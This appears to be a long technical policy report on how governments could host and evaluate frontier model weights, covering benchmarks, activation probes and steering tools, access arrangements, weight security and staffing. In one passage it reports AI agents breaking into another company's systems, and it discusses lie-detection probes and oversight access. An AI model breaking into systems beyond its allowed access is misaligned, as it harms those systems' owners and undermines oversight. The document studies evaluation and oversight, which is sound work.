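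K3 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest public models. If a model's true success rate is 10%, there is a 59% chance that it fails all of five attempts and a 35% chance that it fails all of ten. A team that ran fewer attempts to save GPU time could easily have missed this result.

UK AISI had said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were public, which would add the 70 short tasks. Compute should not be an obstacle. If the limit of 2.5 million tokens counts repeated input, the 350 attempts would produce about 17 million output tokens, which would take one B300 node with a working prefix cache nine hours.

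No government seems to have published a fuller test of K3 by early December 2026. UK AISI's blog listed none as of 26 October, and the joint assessment's page, last updated on 12 August, still describes the results as preliminary. CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* of 8 November, and Congress began asking why in August. Either institute may have tested K3 on its own servers without publishing the results.

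The reason to publish such a test is also weaker than it was in July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored above every other open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. An institute that began with K3 today would be testing a model that Moonshot had already replaced.

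## Reading and changing the model's internal values

A developer's online service does not usually return the activations, the values the model computes while producing each token. A team with its own copy of the model can record the activations, change them while the model generates text, or edit the weights. This takes more engineering than running a benchmark, because several of the techniques that make an inference engine fast also make the activations inaccessible.

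Most such experiments work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A probe is a small classifier that reads a token's vector at some layer and returns a score, for example for whether the model is lying. Steering changes the vector instead. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) takes two vectors from the same layer under contrasting conditions, y⁺ and y⁻, and computes a direction from them:

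v = (y⁺ − y⁻) ÷ ‖y⁺ − y⁻‖

h′ = h + α v

Here h is a vector inside the running model, h′ replaces it, and α sets the strength of the change. If α is too large, the model's writing becomes incoherent.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 published methods and picks ten to represent them. Three of the ten only read values, four change them, and three change them only when some condition is met. Seven of the ten act immediately after a layer's feed-forward network, so a tool that can access that point in every layer can support most of these methods.

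### Why a fast engine hides activations

Some values, such as attention scores, never reach the GPU's main memory. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the full table of attention scores for one head in one layer would take 512 MB at 16 bits per score. To avoid storing it, engines use a fused kernel called FlashAttention, which works through the keys in blocks, adds each block's contribution to the output, and discards the scores.

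Other values do reach memory, but no outside code runs at the right moment to read them. At start-up the engine records its sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays without waiting for the CPU. The usual way to read activations in PyTorch is a hook, a Python function that runs after a chosen layer. Python does not run between layers during a replay, so the hook never runs. Hooks do work in eager mode, where the CPU launches each kernel separately, but the model runs more slowly.

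The engine also puts tokens from many requests into one array and changes the mixture at every step. If sixteen agents are running, a hook receives rows from all of them and must match each row to its agent. UK AISI's tool, *vLLM-Lens*, reads the engine's internal list of token boundaries and request numbers, then applies each operation only to the rows of the request that specified it.

With tensor parallelism, vLLM-Lens reads the vector after the all-reduce, when every GPU has the full vector, so it can copy it from a single GPU. When it steers, it has to make the same change on every GPU, or the GPUs would continue with different vectors. With pipeline parallelism, it has to collect the values from each stage.

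A hook can also run without errors and still be wrong. *VERS* (2026), a steering paper, reports that vLLM keeps the newest layer output and the running total as two separate tensors, so the paper's hook edits their sum. In mixture-of-experts layers, the hook runs after the engine has combined the experts' outputs. A hook that read only one of the two tensors would return a tensor of the right shape, and a probe would probably still give a score.

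The prefix cache causes two further problems. The engine computes no activations for text it reuses. A steered request also leaves altered keys and values in the cache, and an unsteered request with the same beginning could reuse them. Blum and colleagues' system cannot yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix. The simplest precaution is to turn the cache off for these experiments, but long agent runs then need much more compute.

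### A general library, a modified engine or a shared service

TransformerLens and NNsight are general libraries that run the model as ordinary PyTorch code, so a researcher can read or change almost anything. With NNsight, the user writes a few lines of Python as if a layer's output were already available, and the library runs them at the right point in the calculation. NNsight works with any PyTorch model, which would include a closed developer's reference code if that code is in PyTorch.

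These libraries are slow. When Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, the delay between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% for their own system. In UK AISI's test, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 answers while each tool saved one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens finished 8 times faster than plain PyTorch hooks in Hugging Face's Transformers library, 11 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version and 45 times faster than TransformerLens.

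Developers of a competing tool ran each comparison, and UK AISI used the cluster on which it had tuned vLLM-Lens. The NNsight result is also out of date. UK AISI tested version 0.6.3, and by late November 2026 NNsight had reached version 0.8.4. UK AISI also found that a newer development version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

vLLM-Lens is a plugin for reading and changing activations while a model runs in vLLM, a fast inference engine. The user adds a setting to an ordinary request, such as a list of layers to record or a vector to add, and the plugin returns the activations with the answer. It also works as a model connection for Inspect, so a team can attach a probe to an evaluation it already runs. In UK AISI's test, it was about 20% slower than vLLM alone. According to its package page, it works only on the residual stream, and researchers who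 want something else have to edit its source code, though coding agents can do this fairly easily.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that builds its operations into the recorded CUDA graph. The plugin comes with operations for saving the residual stream, saving queries and keys, and steering. Ordinary PyTorch hooks also work, but only in eager mode. To get attention scores, the plugin saves the queries and keys of selected heads and recalculates the scores afterwards. Its example configuration lists 41 heads of an 8-billion-parameter IBM model and saves queries for the last token only.

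Blum and colleagues solve the same problem by changing the attention kernel to keep only scores whose share of the running total exceeds a threshold τ. The total only grows as the kernel processes more keys, so a score's share can only fall, and the kernel cannot miss a score whose final share exceeds τ. A second kernel then calculates the final shares and removes the scores that have dropped below τ. Each token's shares add up to one, so at most 1/τ scores per token can exceed τ in each head and layer. At τ = 0.01, the limit is 100, however long the prompt. The method reduced throughput by 5.2% on 16,000-token prompts, while recalculating the scores reduced it by 19.9%.

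Plugins depend on the engine's internals, which change between versions. Blum and colleagues built theirs on vLLM 0.11.1. Kimi K3 needed a special vLLM image at its release, so a team could not assume such a plugin would work on a new model.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs researchers' experiments on them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works when a model is split across GPUs. NNsight turns the researcher's code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF. The server holding the first slice of the model passes the graph to the servers holding the other slices. All of them run it alongside the model, and the first server gathers the results. NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

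Northeastern University runs NDIF with the University of Illinois' supercomputing centre, on H200 and A40 GPUs. *The Fabric* says NDIF is free for research and teaching, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The largest model on NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. An unofficial copy of an NDIF page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, also lists DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, and describes the hardware as one node of eight H200s and six smaller A40 nodes. If that hardware description is right, K3 would not fit.

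NDIF does not host closed models, but its code is public. A government could install it on its own cluster, where several researchers could share a single loaded copy of a closed model. NDIF gives each user a copy of the parameters to edit, so that one experiment does not disturb another. The government would also have to prevent users from saving the weights as an experiment's result.

| Tool | Largest model with a published result | Speed |
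|---|---|---|
| NNsight on the team's own GPUs | 66 billion parameters | 2.5 times the delay per token when steering an 8-billion model |
| NDIF | 405 billion, or 671 billion on the unofficial page | Published timings stop at 66 billion |
| Blum and colleagues' system | 123 billion | 1.8% slower on average over nine methods |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 trillion | 20% slower than vLLM on a 30-billion model |

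### Activation work above 500 billion parameters

There is little published work on models this large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, well behind the best open-weight models of the time. They attribute part of the gap to engineering, because researchers who go beyond about 70 billion parameters have to combine their experiment's code with the code that splits the model across machines. That survey is more than two years old, but even *Distributed Interpretability and Control*, which describes its method as working at "frontier model scale", tested nothing larger than 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth the size of K3.

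UK AISI's timings for vLLM-Lens are the best public evidence for larger models. Each of the three runs scored 371 role-play samples with three lie-detection probes. The runs used nodes of four H100s, with pipeline parallelism between nodes and tensor parallelism within them.

| Model | Parameters | H100s | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5, 8-bit | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
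| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

The Kimi run used about 1.2 GPU-hours, probably not counting the time to load the model, so a probe experiment on a trillion-parameter model takes little compute once the model is running. UK AISI did not time the same runs without probes, so how much the probes slow down a model of this size is unknown. It also cites a 2026 paper by Read and colleagues as an example of interpretability research on GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

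K3 would probably need new hooks. With Attention Residuals, K3 has no simple running total, so a team would have to decide which vector counts as the residual stream before recording it. KDA has no softmax scores, so methods that rely on attention scores would apply only to the 24 MLA layers.

With a closed model, a sealed engine rules out these experiments unless the developer has built in a way to record activations. Developers may already have internal tools for this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe one from 2021, Anthropic's Garçon, which lets researchers run any code inside a model on a remote cluster but needs a separate copy of the model for each user. A government should ask for the equivalent tool along with the engine. If it gets only reference code, it can use a general library, which is slower but fast enough for a few thousand short prompts. In either case, the team should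 check its hooks before trusting them, by adding a vector of zeros and confirming that the output does not change, and by comparing recorded activations with the developer's for a few prompts.

### Storing activations

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and 7,168 values per layer for each token, according to the configuration in EasyDeL, a software library for running and training models. At 16 bits, saving one vector per layer takes:

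61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 MB per token

One million tokens therefore fill about 0.87 TB, more than the model's own weights at 8 bits. The KV cache for the same model needs about 70 kB per token, a twelfth as much. K3's vectors are the same width, but it has 93 layers and would produce 1.33 TB per million tokens.

Agent tasks reach these sizes quickly. The capture-the-flag example in the previous section had 285 attempts, each with a final history of 388,000 tokens. Recording all of it would take:

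| What the team saves, at DeepSeek-V3's dimensions | Storage for 285 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 97 TB |
| One layer, every token | 1.6 TB |
| Every layer, last token of each turn | 48 GB |

An engine that processes 5,000 tokens a second would produce 4.4 GB of activations every second, which many drives cannot write continuously. vLLM-Lens moves activations to the server's main memory, compresses them without loss and holds them until the request finishes. A single request of 100,000 tokens could occupy 87 GB of main memory before compression.

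A team that already knows what it is looking for can run the probe on the server and save only its score, a few bytes per token, instead of the full vectors. Training the probe still requires full vectors, but usually from only a few layers and a few thousand short texts. The vectors from five layers for a thousand 500-token texts take up 36 GB.

### Editing weights and computing gradients

The team can edit weights without a hook by changing the checkpoint and reloading it, but each attempt requires a restart. Small edits to 4-bit weights may also disappear in rounding, since each weight can take only sixteen values before scaling. An adapter avoids both problems. It is a pair of thin matrices whose product the engine adds to a weight matrix at runtime, so the original weights stay unchanged. vLLM-Lens lets the user choose an adapter for each request.

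Gradients measure how much a small change in each internal value or weight would change the output. Computing them needs different software because inference engines run the model only forwards. The software has to keep each layer's intermediate values, then work back through the layers using a backward version of every kernel, which fast inference kernels usually lack. General PyTorch code has these versions, so NNsight can return the gradient for an internal value. Further training needs much more memory because it also requires a gradient for every weight and, with the usual training method, two running averages of those gradients. For 1 trillion parameters, with weights and gradients at 16 bits and the averages at 32, this takes 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 TB, which is six times the size of the 16-bit weights and about 21 times the size of a 4-bit copy for inference. Holding it would take at least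 six B300 nodes, not counting the saved intermediate values. Training only an adapter needs far less memory because only the adapter's small matrices need gradients and averages. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that the hosting company Fireworks AI offers fine-tuning on models of up to 1 trillion parameters, though this is weak evidence about the engineering involved. Moonshot has gone further with its own software, training the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 into K3.1 Pro.

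## Where the model runs: developer, rented cloud or government site

A government that wants to record a closed model's activations, or give it classified questions, does not always need the weights on its own machines. It can place evaluators inside the developer, use the developer's service with deeper access than customers get, put the model in a locked environment on rented cloud machines, or install it at a government site. These arrangements divide the work differently:

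| Arrangement | Machines | Engine | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff, with evaluators alongside |
| Deeper access through the service | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff |
| Locked environment in a rented cloud | Cloud company | Usually the developer's | Both sides |
| Government site | Government | The developer's or the team's own | Government staff, plus any the developer sends |

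They also allow different experiments. The next table gives the most that each could allow, and a contract may well allow less.

| Experiment | Inside the developer | Deeper service | Rented cloud | Government site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and agent tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading and changing activations | With the developer's tools | Only operations the interface offers | With approved code | If the engine is not sealed |
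| Classified questions | Rarely | Rarely | In a cloud cleared for them | Yes |
| Repeating a test on the same version years later | If the developer keeps it | If the developer keeps it | While the contract lasts | Yes |
| Watching training and internal use | Yes | No | No | No |

### Evaluators inside the developer

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

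Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, and will observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Working inside the developer is the easiest arrangement to engineer, because the model already runs there on the right chips with the right template, so the evaluators do not have to port it or check the setup.

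They can also investigate matters that a government with only a copy of the weights could not. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, in July 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research documented the incident. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes investigating such incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

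Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled.

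OpenAI had announced less by October. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. It had just fired three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, such fear would weaken embedded evaluation in particular, because embedded evaluators learn much of what matters by talking with staff.

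Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", because evaluators need funding for their work. A publicly funded institute would avoid the conflict of interest that comes with taking the developer's money, but the developer could still end its access to the model.

### Deeper access through the developer's service

Government institutes have mostly accessed closed models through their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. CIO Dive reported that CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026.

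Charnock and colleagues divide such access into three levels, which Hurel and colleagues also use. At AL1 an evaluator sends prompts, reads outputs and gets little documentation. At AL2 the evaluator also has partial access to the model's internals, such as the log-probabilities of output tokens, and can fine-tune the model on custom data. At AL3 the evaluator has full access, including to activations, gradients and the weights.

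AL2 would be enough for much of the checking and some of the white-box work that a government might want, but the developer has to build and staff the interface. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack people with experience of the necessary safeguards, or be unable to spare them, and that long evaluations can interfere with release dates. They also note that log-probabilities can expose design details such as the width of the model's internal vectors. Exposing these details harms a company with competitors, but much less than losing the weights would.

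A government using the developer's service cannot see how it is run. The developer may log the questions, which probably rules out the service for classified ones. The developer can also replace the checkpoint without changing the model's name, which matters more to an institute that wants to check a year later whether an odd result was real.

### A locked environment in a rented cloud

The weights can also sit on a cloud company's machines, under rules that neither the developer nor the government can change alone. One clear engineering advantage over a government building is that the government can rent the kind of chip the developer uses and avoid adapting the software to a different one.

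On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing across organisational boundaries. The two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it, as Executive Gov explains.

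An evaluation of this kind could work as follows, although NIST does not describe a particular design. The institute writes its experiment as a program and tests it on a small stand-in model. The developer reads and approves the program but never sees the questions. The locked environment then runs the program on the real weights, which the institute never sees, and releases only the results both sides agreed on in advance, such as scores and the outputs of a probe.

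Research on a model's internals usually means running code, looking at the result and changing the code, perhaps 50 times a day, so a developer who has to read and approve each version would quickly become the bottleneck. The developer can't skip this review, because a short program could copy the weights into its output. The parties could agree on a fixed set of operations, such as reading the residual stream at chosen layers, but that would give the government roughly the same access as a good interface to the developer's own service.

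The hardware for keeping both sides' secrets also needs work. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools must probably become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. For example, they say secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, still require all parties to be online at the same time. The agreement with OpenMined is for research, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its own research, so outsiders may not learn soon whether the approach works on a frontier model.

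### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a closed model at a government site is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The lab had the machine, Venado, before it had the model. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado and delivered it in March 2024, according to the lab's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins an Nvidia GPU of the H100's generation to an Arm-based processor, and 920 chips without GPUs.

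Grace Hopper chips have at least 96 GB of fast memory each, so Venado has about 246 TB, twelve times what the weights of a 10-trillion-parameter model need at 16 bits. The processors and network around the GPUs were less convenient for a commercial engine. Most GPU servers use x86 processors, and software built for those has to be rebuilt for Venado's Arm processors. Venado's nodes also communicate over HPE's Slingshot network, which is more common in scientific supercomputers than in AI data centres. OpenAI has not published how much work either difference caused.

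On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US national laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company will work with Microsoft and "will deploy o1 or another o-series model on Venado" for researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI researchers with security clearances will review how the laboratories use the model and advise on safety.

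Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Joshua Keating's account of a January 2026 visit to Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that an OpenAI representative with armed guards brought the weights of OpenAI's o3 model there in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. The laboratory then moved the supercomputer, Venado, to a classified network so that the model could help with weapons research. Vox dates the move to August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running, but said only that the move had happened "earlier this year". NNSA (2025), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, published nearly the same text but wrote "latest o-series reasoning models" where the laboratory named o3.

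Based on the public record, OpenAI appears to have done the engineering. The January agreement assigned it the work, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) states that "OpenAI has deployed advanced reasoning models" on Venado. The laboratory's announcement credits "collaborative efforts" with other laboratories, industry and academia but does not specify each party's role. Microsoft's share of the work is unclear, and neither side has published the number of engineers involved.

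It is also not public whether the laboratory's staff can inspect the weights. Vox reports that users reach the model from their desktops much as anyone uses a chatbot, and the armed delivery suggests that OpenAI controlled the files closely. Staff may well be able to query the model but not examine its internals. If so, Venado is a precedent for running a closed model on government hardware, but not for the experiments on activations and weights that a safety institute would want to do there.

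The dates give a rough upper limit on the time needed. The announcement came 210 days after the agreement and between three and four months after the weights were delivered. The 210 days include the negotiations over details, the delivery and the network move, and the model was in use well before they ended. OpenAI knew the model, and the GPUs were of a familiar generation, so a government team that received only files should expect to take longer.

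Scientists used o3 before Venado moved to the classified network, so OpenAI's engineers could probably find most of the faults while the machine was still easy to work on. But the move also cut off research projects running on Venado. According to Vox, that is a big reason the laboratory planned two new machines, Mission for weapons work and Vision for less secret science. NNSA (2026) announced in July that HPE will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. An evaluation institute would face the same choice on a smaller scale, because a node that has handled classified questions normally can't go back to ordinary work. A team that wants to do both kinds of work needs two clusters or has to finish its open experiments first.

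### Other government deployments

Apart from Gemini on customers' own servers, most public examples are either unclassified or don't use closed models. The ChatGPT and Grok versions on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform are accredited only for controlled unclassified information, according to Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Argonne National Laboratory runs models on its own computers for researchers at several national laboratories. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss among them, all open-weight and far smaller than Kimi K3. Argonne's service is evidence for the easier half of the problem, that a government laboratory can operate public inference engines for many users.

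The weapons laboratories have also trained a prototype model of their own. Each holds data that it cannot send to the others, so each trains on its own machines and they exchange only the weights (Sandia Lab News, 2025). According to the article, they built the model because commercial ones "often fall short" on their questions. Some government staff therefore already work with model weights on separate secure systems, and a safety institute might find it easier to borrow such people than to hire them.

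The Pentagon used Anthropic's models for classified work before their relationship broke down. It designated the company a security risk in March 2026, according to CIO Dive. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. After such a break, a government could still have a working copy of a model's weights but nobody to ask for help when the inference engine fails. An agreement over weights should therefore specify what happens to the copy, and to the developer's support for it, if relations break down.

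### What protecting the weights adds

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a site could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the site could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
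| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber units |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those units |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems and giving fewer people access. For the highest security level, they add completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. However well a government site is guarded, keeping a copy there works against the first recommendation because it adds to the systems that hold the weights.

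Limits on outgoing data suit evaluations well because transcripts are much smaller than model weights. If a site lets out 1 GB a day, K3's 1,561 GB would take more than four years to leave by that route. The complete transcripts of the capture-the-flag run described earlier, with 285 attempts of up to 388,000 tokens, come to roughly 0.4 GB of text and could leave in about ten hours. The limits suit experiments on internal values much less well, since recording a single layer for all those tokens would produce about as much data as K3's weights. Researchers would have to analyze that data inside the site and take out only their conclusions. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out, and K3 fits on one 2 TB drive. For this reason, Nevo and colleagues include insiders in their security levels, and such a site needs vetted staff, locked rooms and a record of every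 drive.

Engineering is slower on an isolated network because the team can't download a patch or a newer driver. Someone has to bring each file in, and security staff have to scan and approve it. If each import takes two working days and the team needs ten before the model runs correctly, it spends four weeks waiting. The user who installed K3 on H200s got past six failures partly by switching engines and reading current recipes, and K3's launch software came as a special image with pre-release libraries. On an isolated network, the engines, recipes and image would all have had to be imported.

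Getting help from the developer is also harder, because its engineers may not have clearances, which often take months to obtain. Engineers without clearances could not read a log that contains a classified prompt, so the team would have to reproduce the fault with an unclassified prompt before describing it to anyone outside.

The team can avoid much of this delay by preparing outside the isolated environment. It can keep an identical, unclassified node, install the whole software stack there with an open-weight model of similar size and the developer's tiny test model, and bring in a complete mirror of the libraries once everything works. This requires a second machine, which seems worthwhile for any team that would otherwise encounter its first engine fault inside the isolated environment.

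### Should a government hold the weights?

The research on access supports deep access more clearly than a government copy of the weights. In a 2024 paper, as summarised by Hurel and colleagues, Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that tests which only read a model's outputs can misidentify what causes its behaviour, and that rigorous audits may need white-box access. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer cannot publish only its best runs when outsiders can return to an unchanged model.

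They prefer a controlled interface to handing over the weights, and think technical, legal and physical safeguards, including temporary accounts, on-site review rooms and escorts, can probably deal with most of the remaining risk. Holding the weights would add little if the developer cooperated as agreed. The case for a copy of the weights therefore rests on doubts about the developer's cooperation and on secrets the government won't share. Recent events give the doubts some support. The accord is voluntary, Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, and OpenAI's dismissals have frightened some of the staff evaluators need to talk to.

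A government team that runs its own copy still depends on the developer, however, for the engine, the reference outputs and the assurance that these are the weights of its strongest model. The team also receives only the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings of the test. A government copy on its own cluster, with its own harness and tools, is a different setting from the one in which the developer's agents caused trouble.

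Using the developer's machines is also faster. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, or about one every three and a half weeks over two years. If each had been a closed model that took even one month to install, a single team installing one at a time would have needed two and a half years for installation alone.

Most evaluations of a new closed model seem better done at the developer or through its service, with as much access to internals as the government can negotiate. Embedded evaluators are better for questions about training and internal use. A government site makes sense for a few models that matter enough to test for years, and for questions too secret to show the developer. At its own site, the government should ask for an inference engine it can inspect, because with a sealed one it would have to secure the weights and would learn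 hardly more than it could through the developer's service.

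## Staff, compute and time needed before the first experiment

A government that decides to hold a model's weights needs engineers and machines. No institute seems to have published the cost of either for a closed frontier model, so any total has to combine reported times and prices with assumptions. Here, "estimate" means a judgement not based on a published figure, and "calculated" means worked out from other figures.

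Setup time here starts when the team has both the weights and enough accelerators to hold them, and ends when the team gets a benchmark score from a copy it has checked. It excludes the contract with the developer, procurement, hiring and security clearances, which for a closed model could easily take longer than the engineering.

### Five roles

| Role | Work before the first experiment | Where a government could borrow or buy it |
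|---|---|---|
| Distributed inference engineer | Chooses the layout, sets up the engine, finds faults in loading and start-up | Hosting companies, engine developers, the model's developer |
| Kernel engineer | Writes or repairs operations that the engine lacks for this model or chip | Chip makers, the model's developer |
| Cluster and network operator | Installs drivers, connects nodes and storage, replaces failed machines | Cloud companies, national laboratories |
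| Security engineer | Controls access to the weights, isolates the sandboxes, approves imported files | Defence and intelligence agencies |
| Evaluation engineer | Compares the copy with the original, connects the harness, reads the logs | Mostly the institute's own staff |

For an open-weight model, one person can cover several of these roles. If a public engine already supports the model on the team's chips, nobody has to write kernels, and a cloud company does most of the operator's work. Two people could probably handle the rest, one who knows inference engines and one who knows evaluations.

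A closed model needs more specialised people. The first two roles are the hardest to fill because few engineers have divided a trillion-parameter model among GPUs or written kernels for one, and most of those work for AI developers, hosting companies or chip makers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants CAISI to be able to recruit talented people "for tours of duty", which would suit kernel work because a team needs it for only a few months per model.

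Security clearances make it harder to borrow experts. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow and restrictive clearance procedures can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. An unclassified copy of the cluster would also reduce this problem.

Institutes could also save each other most of the set-up work on an open-weight model by sharing a working container and its settings. For a closed model, the developer's contract would have to allow this. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the United States and nine other governments already share evaluation methods through an international network.

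### What the published times include

The shortest published setup time is Hyperstack's for Kimi K3, about 52 minutes from renting four nodes to having a working server. This is for a run without errors, and it excludes the time needed to find the right commands or to test the copy of the model beyond a few sample requests.

A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in a Just Security article seeing CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. It is unclear from the article whether CAISI ran its own copy. If it did, public inference engines saved it time, because R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier.

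CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. But the report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was still working on it at least 31 days after the release. In that time it ran nine capability benchmarks, tested the model's safeguards and resistance to hijacking, and wrote 21 pages. The first checked score must have come much earlier, probably within the first week or two.

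Publication dates also depend on politics. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, although the GLM-5.2 report and the joint assessment of K3 are both dated July. A long delay before publication is therefore weak evidence of how fast the engineers worked.

| Case | Time | What the clock covers | What it leaves out |
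|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperstack, Kimi K3 | 52 minutes | Rental, download and start-up | Finding the settings, checking the copy |
| CAISI, DeepSeek-R1, according to Just Security | Within a week | Release to test | Months before any publication |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | 7 days | Announcement to published cyber results | All self-hosting, since the weights were not yet public |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 22 days by its date, at least 31 by its contents | Release to finished report | The date of the first score |
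| Los Alamos, OpenAI's o3 | 210 days | Agreement to announcement | The date when the model first answered a question |

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, which is also consistent with getting from model weights to a published report in a few weeks.

The Los Alamos case is the only one with a closed model, but its timeline is the least useful for estimating engineering time because it also includes the negotiations and the move to a classified network.

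None of these cases covers a government team porting a model by itself. The nearest public comparison is vLLM's first version for TPUs, which took a group of specialists two months for models at most one-fortieth the size of K3.

### An open-weight model with public engine support

For a model like K3 on one rented B300 node, the work is well enough known to estimate step by step.

| Step | Person-days (estimate) |
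|---|---|
| Reserve the machine, set up access and storage | 1–3 |
| Copy, verify and load the weights | 1–2 |
| Find engine settings that work | 1–6 |
| Compare prompts, tool calls and two benchmark scores with the developer's | 4–8 |
| Connect the harness and the sandboxes | 2–5 |
| Run the first benchmark and read its logs | 1–4 |
| Total (calculated) | 10–28 |

Two people would need one to three weeks to prepare for the first experiment. Reserving eight accelerators around the clock for that time comes to 1,344 to 4,032 accelerator-hours. Getting the model to answer takes less than half of the work in both columns, and checking the copy is the largest single step.

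The low end assumes a node that the official recipes support. A team with older chips should plan for the high end or beyond, given what happened to the user with sixteen H200s.

### A closed model, with and without a working stack

A closed model is easier to set up if the developer sends containers built for the same chips the government has. This would take an estimated four to eight people, including two or three of the developer's engineers, four to ten weeks. The model's size is unknown, so the estimate assumes 16 to 32 B300s, enough to hold 3 trillion parameters at 8 or 16 bits.

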